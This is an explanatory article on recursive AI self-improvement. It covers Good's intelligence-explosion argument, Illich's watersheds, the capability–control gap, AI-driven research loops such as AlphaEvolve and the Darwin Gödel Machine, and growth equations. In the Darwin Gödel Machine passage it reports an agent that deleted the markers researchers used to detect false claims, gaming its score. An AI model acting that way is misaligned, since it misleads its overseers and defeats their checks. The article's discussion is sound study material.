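# Self-improving AI tools and the idea of a runaway "super-watershed" in technology

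## What self-improving AI tools are, and what a super-watershed would be

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) does some or all of the work of making better AI, which then does that work better. This work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), includes developing ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training and testing systems. AI systems already help write the code for new systems and run experiments on them, and the leading companies talk openly about handing over more of the work. If each improvement sped up the next one enough, AI might make years of progress in months or less, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

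A super-watershed would be the point past which AI tools improve themselves faster than their makers can understand or direct. The worry is as much about people as about machines, and it has roots in a 1970s critique of hospitals, schools and cars. The idea of runaway self-improvement is a little older than that critique.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

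- Premise 1: People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
- Premise 2: Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- Premise 3: Each new machine can in turn design a better one.
- Conclusion: Machine intelligence will "explode" and leave human intelligence far behind.

The first two premises support only one step of improvement. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines, and since people designed that machine, a better designer ought to be able to improve on it. The explosion depends on repeating this step, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good left the repetition implicit. The first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI R&D.

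Repetition is also the easiest part of the argument to doubt. A machine might be a better designer than its predecessor and still find the next improvement so much harder that the gains shrink with each step. The argument doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes, and the behavior of a feedback loop depends on both. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for any loop of this kind, including one that only multiplies the speed of progress and one that soon stops. An explosion is one possible result, so the two terms should be kept distinct.

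The summary of Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In it, Good also guessed that the first one would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which has aged well. Good declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Retellings often drop that condition, though an article in Gizmodo includes it. Good's argument therefore involved a loss of human understanding from the start, and Good hoped that the machine itself would make up for it.

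### How developers make an AI model

Designing today's systems involves several activities, and an AI can take over some much more easily than others. Good treated "designing a machine" as a single activity.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a vast body of text, a fragment at a time, and predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The model learns grammar, chemistry and programming because they help with prediction, without developers writing them in by hand.

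A freshly pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a faulty program. A human rater, another model, or an automatic check that the repaired program runs then scores each attempt. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

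Engineers build a scaffold around the finished model, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold might let the model run a piece of code, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary. Engineers can change the scaffold without retraining the model. This matters for self-improvement because a scaffold change can take minutes, while training a large new model takes weeks or months.

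Progress in AI depends on four inputs. The first is compute, the processing power available for training, running or experimenting with AI. The compute used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). The second is algorithms, which get more out of the same compute as they improve. The third is data, which supplies the text for pretraining and the tasks for reinforcement learning. The fourth is research labour, the people who think of improvements and test them.

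The feedback loop closes when AI begins to supply the research labour. If an AI can do research as well as a person, the amount of AI labour equals the compute set aside for research multiplied by the AI's efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes this relation from recent economic models. If a new algorithm halves the compute that each AI researcher uses, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, all of which can search for the next such algorithm. Chips are harder to bring into the loop because someone has to manufacture them.

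### What counts as self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" to mean at least three different things, and some disagreements about whether it is happening arise from these different meanings.

The oldest idea of self-improving AI is a program that rewrites its own code. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this as an AI taking its own files as input and improving them. This doesn't quite fit modern systems, because a language model's abilities are in its weights, which neither people nor the model can read and edit line by line like source code. The model can, however, directly rewrite its scaffold, which is ordinary software.

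An AI can also help build its successor by writing training code, designing experiments or producing practice tasks. The result is a new model with new weights. This is much closer to what Good described, though strictly speaking the AI doesn't improve itself, because the old model stays unchanged and the improvement appears in its successor. People may still do almost all of the work, or almost none.

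In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the engineer Eric Drexler describes a research field full of specialised tools, many of them AI systems, that each make some routine task less work. Drexler calls the picture of one entity modifying itself towards superintelligence a "legacy view" that predates modern AI. One example, older than today's models, is software such as Theano, which automated the derivation of gradients, the quantities that show which way to adjust each weight when training a neural network. Researchers once had to derive them by hand for every new family of models. In Drexler's account, this automation, together with large datasets and fast graphics processors, set off the deep learning revolution. Another example is smarter methods of searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training begins. These methods often reduce the computation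 needed tenfold or more compared with trying every combination on a grid.

Each saving lets researchers attempt more ambitious projects, and some of those projects produce better tools. Drexler argues that removing one bottleneck gives only an incremental gain, because the remaining ones still limit progress, while removing all of them would be revolutionary. No single tool has to be general, because coordinating the tools is just another task and a network of narrow systems can be general as a whole.

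Good's argument involved a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities. In this account, tools that cover the tasks of AI research would be enough to speed up that research a great deal. But the account is a weaker argument against Good's conclusion than the phrase "legacy view" suggests, because Drexler also expects research tasks to be fully automated and treats only the timing as open. Once tools do nearly all the tasks and also coordinate them, such a network is hard to distinguish from an AI that builds its successor.

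In practice, the difference is that human researchers work between the many tools, which gives people many places to examine the process, slow it down or stop it. But those researchers could gradually stop mattering, and the change would be easy to miss because no single event would mark it.

### Illich's two watersheds

The Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich wrote about gradual passages of this sort. In *Tools for Conviviality* (Illich, 1973), he argued that when an enterprise grows beyond a certain scale, it first frustrates the purpose it was meant to serve and then becomes a threat to society. Illich used the word "tool" for any object or institution that people have rationally designed, including drills, syringes, power stations, factories, school curricula and marriage laws. Medicine is a tool in this sense, and it is the book's main example.

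Illich dated medicine's first watershed to around 1913, when a patient with one of the standard diseases of the time began to have a better than even chance that a medical school graduate would provide an effective treatment. The benefits were easy to verify. Clean water reduced infant deaths from diarrhoea, and quinine could control malaria. Illich gave doctors only part of the credit and attributed the great fall in death rates mainly to changes in sanitation, agriculture, marketing and general attitudes to life.

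Illich dates the second watershed to 1955. By then it had become evident that medicine was creating new kinds of disease, among them infections by drug-resistant microbes and genetic damage from X-rays before birth. Illich also had wider changes in mind. Hospitals spent huge sums on prolonging sick lives with machines. Mothers, aunts and neighbours lost their place in the care of the sick, so demand for professional care grew faster than the profession could meet it. Meanwhile, doctors went on reporting progress, measured against goals they had set for themselves.

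A radical monopoly is the dominance of a whole type of product rather than one brand. Cars have one in Los Angeles, because the city is built around them in a way that practically rules out getting about on foot or by bicycle. They have displaced something people could do for themselves, and people now depend on them whether they like it or not. By contrast, if a single company sells all the soft drinks in a country, a thirsty person can still drink water.

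The other term is counterproductivity, which Illich develops in a later book, *Medical Nemesis*. It means that an industry produces so much that it paralyses people's ability to act on their own, and so works against its own purpose. Illich carefully distinguished this from declining marginal utility, as when a medical test helps slightly less than the one before it. He thought cars had become counterproductive because they took up more of a society's time than they saved.

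The evidence for the second watershed is mixed. The harms were real, and antibiotic resistance has become a far bigger problem since 1973. But life expectancy in rich countries kept rising for decades after 1955, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that professional medicine had become a major threat to health. Illich answered that the most important harms (illusion, loneliness, prolonged suffering) escape conventional measurement. That may be true, but it makes the threshold very hard to locate, and Illich conceded that his argument did not strictly depend on the two dates. The watersheds are more useful for describing how a tool can become harmful than for dating when medicine became so.

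### A third watershed and a super-watershed

Fifty years later, Leão (2023) proposed a third watershed in *Imagination lost*. Following Illich, Leão distinguishes several ways a tool can defeat its purpose. A car stuck in traffic is technically counterproductive. The damage is structural when roads leave no way to walk from one place to another, and symbolic when people start to think of themselves as beings who need to be transported. Leão's third watershed is the point where symbolic damage is so entrenched that people no longer perceive it as damage and look to more technology as the cure. The essay's example is the belief that electric cars will solve too much traffic. Past this point, Leão writes, tools become "systems that cannot be shut down".

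One problem with the theory is that if failing to notice the damage is the sign of having crossed the threshold, anyone who disagrees with Leão about electric cars becomes evidence for it. Still, the theory adds a point missing from Illich's two watersheds. People can correct a tool only while they can still see how it affects them, and they may lose that ability without any visible event.

"Super-watershed" has no standard definition. In the sense that matters here, self-improvement outrunning the makers' ability to understand or direct it, the word compares two speeds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put a similar comparison into symbols, as a "capability–control gap":

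G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, public authorities and technical safeguards to follow what those systems do, test them, restrict them and stop them. The gap G widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand and cannot be used for calculation, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

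Likewise, a company could cross a super-watershed and remain safe for a while as its safety margin shrinks. Understanding a technology is also different from being able to direct it. Engineers can halt a training run whose results they cannot explain, and they might understand a system well while competition leaves them no room to change course. A super-watershed also differs from an intelligence explosion, because makers with good enough AI tools for oversight might keep up with very fast progress, while careless ones could fall behind slow progress.

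Illich's theory fits this idea in some respects. It concerns tools that escape their users' purposes, and it treats ownership as secondary, because some tools do damage whoever owns them and it makes no sense to speak of owning a tool that nobody can control. One of the dangers Illich lists is "cancerous acceleration", social change so fast that legal, cultural and political precedents no longer offer guidance. Illich also writes that automation has made the jet pilot an operator guided by data that a computer digests, who is in the cockpit either for lack of a better computer or because the unions insist.

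Illich's sense of "tool" is broad enough to include an AI company, with its researchers, data centres and models, because the company is a designed system for producing knowledge. The company as a whole plainly improves itself, in the way Drexler describes with his network of research aids.

In other respects the theory does not fit. Illich's thresholds concern scale and dependence. Medicine passed its second watershed because there was too much of it and people could no longer manage without it. Human professionals and managers, rather than the tools themselves, drove the expansion at every stage. A super-watershed could in principle arrive inside one laboratory, while few people depended on the technology, if the models there were improving one another fast enough. Illich worried about patients, pupils and pedestrians losing control, whereas in a super-watershed the experts would lose it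 first. The remedy in *Tools for Conviviality* is for citizens to agree politically on limits for their tools and keep adjusting them. Such agreements take years, so they can work for an institution that grows slowly but might come too late for AI that improves itself quickly.

### The case for "tool AI"

O'Neill and colleagues, who work in ecological and "post-growth" economics, nonetheless draw on Illich to propose policy for AI. They start from his distinction between industrial tools, which create dependence, and convivial tools, which enlarge what a person can do and stay under that person's control. They argue that AI can be convivial when it works as a tool but not when it acts as an agent that reduces human autonomy. They therefore want policy to favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over "agentic AI", which makes decisions on people's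 behalf. They cite a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. They also point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that a non-agentic system can speed up science.

Illich's own tests for a convivial tool are more demanding than the tool/agent distinction. Anyone should be able to use the tool easily, without a licence, as often or as seldom as they like, and for a purpose they choose. Illich's example was the telephone, because the company that runs the lines cannot define what callers say to each other. An AI developer, by contrast, uses training to shape how the model answers everyone, even when the model never acts on its own. O'Neill and colleagues partly address this by calling for AI to be governed as a commons, with democratic ownership of the companies that make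 it.

A ban on agents would remove the systems most able to run a research programme by themselves, which could slow the self-improvement loop considerably but would not break it. The aids in Drexler's account are exactly the kind of tools that O'Neill and colleagues recommend, and a non-agentic system that helps scientists work faster will also help AI researchers work faster.

Michael Sacasas, a writer steeped in Illich, raises a more basic objection in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026). He argues that AI is an environment, and that calling it a tool encourages the false belief that careful users stay unchanged by it. Unlike a tool, which a person can pick up and put down, an environment changes people from within, however vigilant they are. Sacasas is answering the everyday claim that AI is "just a tool", not O'Neill and colleagues in particular, but his argument is still relevant to their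 work because it draws on Illich's later thinking. Late in life, Illich judged his earlier work inadequate because he had come to believe that the age of tools had given way, around the middle of the twentieth century, to an age of systems, which nobody can stand outside. If that is right, *Tools for Conviviality* is a weak basis for any policy that sorts AI into tools and agents.

Sacasas offers little evidence that careful use fails to protect people. Much of it is testimony, such as a report from a reader at a company of 600,000 that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. The objection also doesn't defeat the whole case for tool AI. Even if such a system weakens its users' judgment, it removes some ways of losing control because it cannot act on its own. But AI makers would need good judgment to notice a super-watershed, and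 they are among the heaviest users of their own products.

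## How AI tools are used to improve AI tools

Most loops that use AI to improve AI have the same design. An AI proposes a change to an AI system, a test scores the changed version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. The loops differ in what the AI may change, such as code, a chip, a scaffold or the training data, and in how reliable the test is. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that every category it covers "lives or dies by the reliability of its improvement signal", meaning the score or judgment that separates better versions from worse ones.

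### Faster code and algorithms

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaEvolve to search for better computer programs. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it poorly, and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs so far into a prompt, Google's Gemini language models write altered versions, and the evaluator scores them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. The system keeps a varied population of programs because a search that modifies only the best program so far tends to get stuck. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, scoring programs on several measures often improves results even when only one measure matters, perhaps because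 programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples.

In one well-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The standard method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. Matrix multiplication is the arithmetic at the core of neural networks. The result is easy to check because the evaluator rounds the entries of each solution to multiples of one half and then tests whether the algebra is exactly correct.

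The gains for Google's own AI were more mundane. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made one important routine in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine originally took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup could have saved. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a common routine in language models, by up to 32.5%, and wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

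This is a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and made Gemini cheaper to train. But a 1% saving does very little to help find the next one. The larger benefit may be the research labour saved. Google DeepMind says optimising such a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small and fast store of data, while similar work had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code had probably received less expert attention than Gemini's, so there was more room to improve it. The report also showcases the company's own product, so it likely leaves out failures.

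AlphaEvolve only works on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, and a good check can be hard to write. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments with the system within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible because a first evaluator may take an afternoon to write, but a program can score well on it and still miss what the expert wanted.

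Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a narrower version of this loop as a test of each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The training company Data Science Dojo reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, reached about 70x.

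The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, as Anthropic points out. The code behind a frontier model has far less than a test exercise, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better guide to the gains still available there. Comparing models on the same task is more informative, and it shows very fast progress within a year. The comparison with humans is less clear, because it does not show how far a person would get in several weeks. The exercise also does not measure skill at research as a whole. When Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1 later in 2026, it still judged the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers.

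### AI-designed chips

Google also uses an AI system, AlphaChip, to help lay out its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the specialised chips that run its AI. AlphaChip places the blocks of a circuit one at a time, and its training rewards layouts with short wiring and little congestion. Some chip-design researchers outside Google dispute how much AlphaChip improves on conventional layout software.

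AlphaEvolve works on a different part of the design, the circuit descriptions that engineers write in a language called Verilog. A language model can edit Verilog like any other code. In 2025 AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers had to verify that the altered circuit still computed the right results, and then built it into an upcoming TPU. By May 2026, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon.

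AI can shorten other steps too. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, run several times faster. But this loop still takes much longer to complete than the software loops because someone has to manufacture and install the chips. People and conventional tools also still do most of the chip's design.

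### Proving and testing

Engineers can often prove mathematically that a new circuit does the same job as the old one, but proving that a change makes a whole AI system better is much harder. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber nevertheless designed a self-improving program, the Gödel machine, around such a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Gödel machine as the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement.

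A Gödel machine does two things at once. One part of the program works on its task, while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the reward the machine is supposed to maximise, and all of the machine's own code. The machine may rewrite any of this code, including the proof search, but only after it has proved that

expected reward if it makes the rewrite now > expected reward if it keeps its code and goes on searching

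This condition is demanding because the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the search might still find. A change that passes therefore can't be short-sighted, at least if the axioms are true.

Nobody knows how to supply such axioms for a modern language model. Whether a new training recipe makes a model better at chemistry depends on the training data, billions of weights and the questions chemists will ask. There is no known way to derive the answer, but a developer can train the model and measure it. Even with good axioms, some helpful rewrites would have no proof, because of the incompleteness theorems of Kurt Gödel, the logician after whom Schmidhuber named the machine. A machine that rewrites itself only after finding a proof might therefore never change.

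Working systems judge changes by testing them, so they can mistake a change for an improvement. Suppose that 80 agents each have a true success rate of 50% and each takes a benchmark of 100 tasks. By luck alone, the best of them would typically score about 62. A loop that keeps the top scorer would record a 12-point improvement where none exists. A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

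### Agents that edit their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the idea of a program that rewrites its own code and replaces the proof with a benchmark. The program is a coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent edits only the scaffold. The algorithm goes roughly as follows:

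1. Start an archive that contains one simple coding agent and its benchmark score.
2. Pick a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances, and so does having few offspring.
3. Use the logs of the parent's past attempts to suggest an improvement, and have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Run the resulting child on the benchmark.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Return to step 2.

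The archive is the "Darwin" part. It can keep a change that does nothing useful today but may become valuable after a second change, whereas a system that kept only its best agent would discard it. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), says that a useful lineage need not improve at every generation.

The agents raised their score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. Their changes to themselves included better tools for editing files and ways to review their own solutions. One agent also cheated when the researchers tried to train out false claims about having used a tool. It removed the markers they relied on to detect such claims, and so got a perfect score without fixing the problem.

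The gains are limited because the scaffold can only draw out what the underlying model can already do. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and scoring children, and these stayed fixed. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at fixing software gets better at improving itself. This is plausible because both are coding tasks, but a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, showed that an agent's current score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. It therefore chooses which agents to develop by estimating the potential of a whole lineage.

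In Hyperagents, another successor, both the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it can be edited. This reduces the reliance on coding, because the modifying agent can change separately from the task agent. According to Liu and colleagues, however, the surrounding rules for testing and accepting changes are not necessarily all editable.

### Automated experiments

Changing a scaffold doesn't change the model, but other loops run experiments on the training process to try to produce better models. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released a small example called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the training code for nanochat, Karpathy's compact language model, and trains the model. The agent keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text that wasn't in its training data.

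Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, and it found around 20 changes that helped. When he tried them on a 24-layer version, all of them carried over and their benefits added up. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11%. The second test matters more than the size of the saving, since it guards against changes that looked good by chance or suited only the smaller model. AI companies rely on the same kind of transfer because they can run thousands of experiments on small models but very few on large ones. However, a 24-layer nanochat is still tiny next to a frontier model, so the result is only weak evidence that such changes would carry over to one.

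In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious project, in which agents based on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. The measure of success was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

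The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute.

The two figures reflect different amounts of work, since 800 hours is several times what two people work in a week. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, and running them in parallel avoids most of the wait. A more serious limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited their particular experiment, which is a risk whenever a loop optimizes for one score for a long time. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

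It is harder to test how well a model chooses what to try next than how well it carries out an experiment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These results show progress between models, but they overstate how well the models compare with people, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

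A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) similarly said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that an AI that can't tell whether its own work is good may stall after the first round of improvement.

### AI-made training data and practice tasks

Developers also use models to produce training data for other models. A model can learn from its own output too, because checking that output adds new information. In a method called STaR, for example, a model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers, the system discards the attempts that reach a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. A model that solves a hard problem one time in ten can learn this way to solve it more often. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as in mathematics and programming.

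Some newer systems also create the problems they train on. In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves reasoning tasks, and a computer checks them by running code. R-Zero uses a "challenger" that learns to set problems and a "solver" that learns to answer them. The problems adapt as the solver improves, so the solver keeps getting useful practice. In Self-Play SWE-RL, one model alternates between inserting bugs into real programs and repairing them, and the bugs become more complex over time. A good programmer could set such exercises, but not in the quantities that training uses.

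No program can check the quality of an essay, a piece of advice or the answer to most ethical questions, but developers can use a model as the judge instead. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and then learns from AI-generated preferences. This makes feedback easy to produce, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. They also cite work showing that repeated training on generated data can narrow the range of a model's output or make it worse. Rare kinds of text are easy to miss in a sample, so each generation of models may be trained on fewer of them than the last.

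### Improving a system and improving its ability to improve

A company could run any of these loops for years and get better AI without getting better at improving AI. Suppose that an unchanging procedure adds five points to a system's score in every round. The system keeps improving, but the eleventh round adds no more than the first. If each round also improved the procedure, the first three gains might be 5, 6 and 7.2 points. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this second case, in which a system improves its own ability to make improvements.

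*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a more exact definition. A system produces "recursive gain" if it helps make a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this gain to continue across a sequence of systems. Most of the systems described above meet the broad definition, which requires only that AI do some of the work, but few have good evidence of meeting this stricter one.

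A rising score can't show whether the procedure that improves a system (the "improver") has itself become better, because the system and the improver may both have changed. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which researchers take two identical copies of a starting system, let the old improver work on one and the new improver on the other with the same budget, and compare the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a simpler comparison, running the whole loop once with an improver that could change and once with a fixed one. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a full run, but not whether the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same start.

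The published evidence is thin. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, gathered up to October 2026, that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four had run a swap test with identical starting points and matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four, and the fourth had mixed results. Only 20 of the 90 studies repeated their full loop and independently checked the results, so many of the reported gains could be partly due to luck.

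MetaRSI is probably the most informative of the four. Starting from the same system, an updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The loop had therefore produced a better improver, at least for this task. But Liu and colleagues note that the gain per round shrank with both improvers, whereas compounding would make it grow. The shrinking gains may partly reflect the benchmark, since any score with a maximum has to level off eventually.

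A system called AIDE² had a less encouraging result. Its loop produced a new research agent, which the researchers then tested as an improver in place of the original. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart.

To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that each new improver's advantage over the last keeps growing, after accounting for the resources used to make it. The 2026 surveys don't find this. Liu and colleagues treat the existing results as evidence about particular settings rather than proof of "indefinitely accelerating recursion", and Chen and colleagues discuss another survey that found limited evidence for compounding. Both surveys draw on published research, but the companies with the most compute publish only part of what they do.

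## When a feedback loop runs away: the mathematics

Whether the gains from self-improvement compound depends on how the speed of AI progress changes as the AI gets better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University starts from the equation that most models of the loop use:

dA/dt = kA^r

A measures how good the AI is at research, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, however good the AI is. Doubling A doubles the yearly gain if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

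Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), which explains why an exponent of 1 is the dividing line:

- **r below 1:** The growth rate falls as A rises. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- **r equal to 1:** The growth rate stays constant, and so does the doubling time. This is exponential growth.
- **r above 1:** The growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and A reaches infinity at a definite date.

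Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date. In this equation the two always occur together, but in other equations they need not.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the same three cases using what economists call an elasticity, here the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1%. In the equation above, the elasticity is r. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that it stays constant, which matters a great deal for forecasting.

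### Where the exponent comes from

Nothing in the equation explains why r should have one value rather than another. Recent models mostly get it from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who proposed this equation for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

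The first, λ, is at most 1 because people who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by about 74% instead of 100%.

The second parameter, β, represents how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β is 0.4, the growth rate that the same researchers can sustain falls by about 24% each time A doubles.

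With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress slows. Jones argued that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because better technology also supported a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. If AI can do research as well as people, AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, L = CA, where A now stands for the research work an AI does per unit of compute. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

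dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1, and the loop runs away, exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder, which divides it by 2^β.

Another way to write the condition is λ/β > 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. It is popular because researchers can estimate it from historical data without estimating λ and β separately. Cunningham and colleagues show that during steady growth it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency had doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, the returns would be 2.

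*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses r for the returns to research, λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, r is 2 in the first notation and 1.4 in the second. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so confusing them doesn't affect the conclusion about whether the loop runs away, but it does affect the calculated speed. From here on, r means the exponent.

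Since A measures efficiency, the model describes what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". The number of AI researchers grows rapidly, but none of them has to become more intelligent. Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence whenever that was more effective. That lower bound is reasonable only if AI can already do the whole research job and fixed compute doesn't delay the experiments.

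### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so r determines how long every later doubling takes.

| Exponent r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 1 month | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |
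| 1.1 | 0.93 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 22 months | 13.9 years | never |

Each date in the last column is the sum of a geometric series, which equals the first doubling time divided by one minus the ratio. At an exponent of 1.4, that is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 50 months. A takes nearly four years to grow 1,000-fold, then reaches infinity about three months later.

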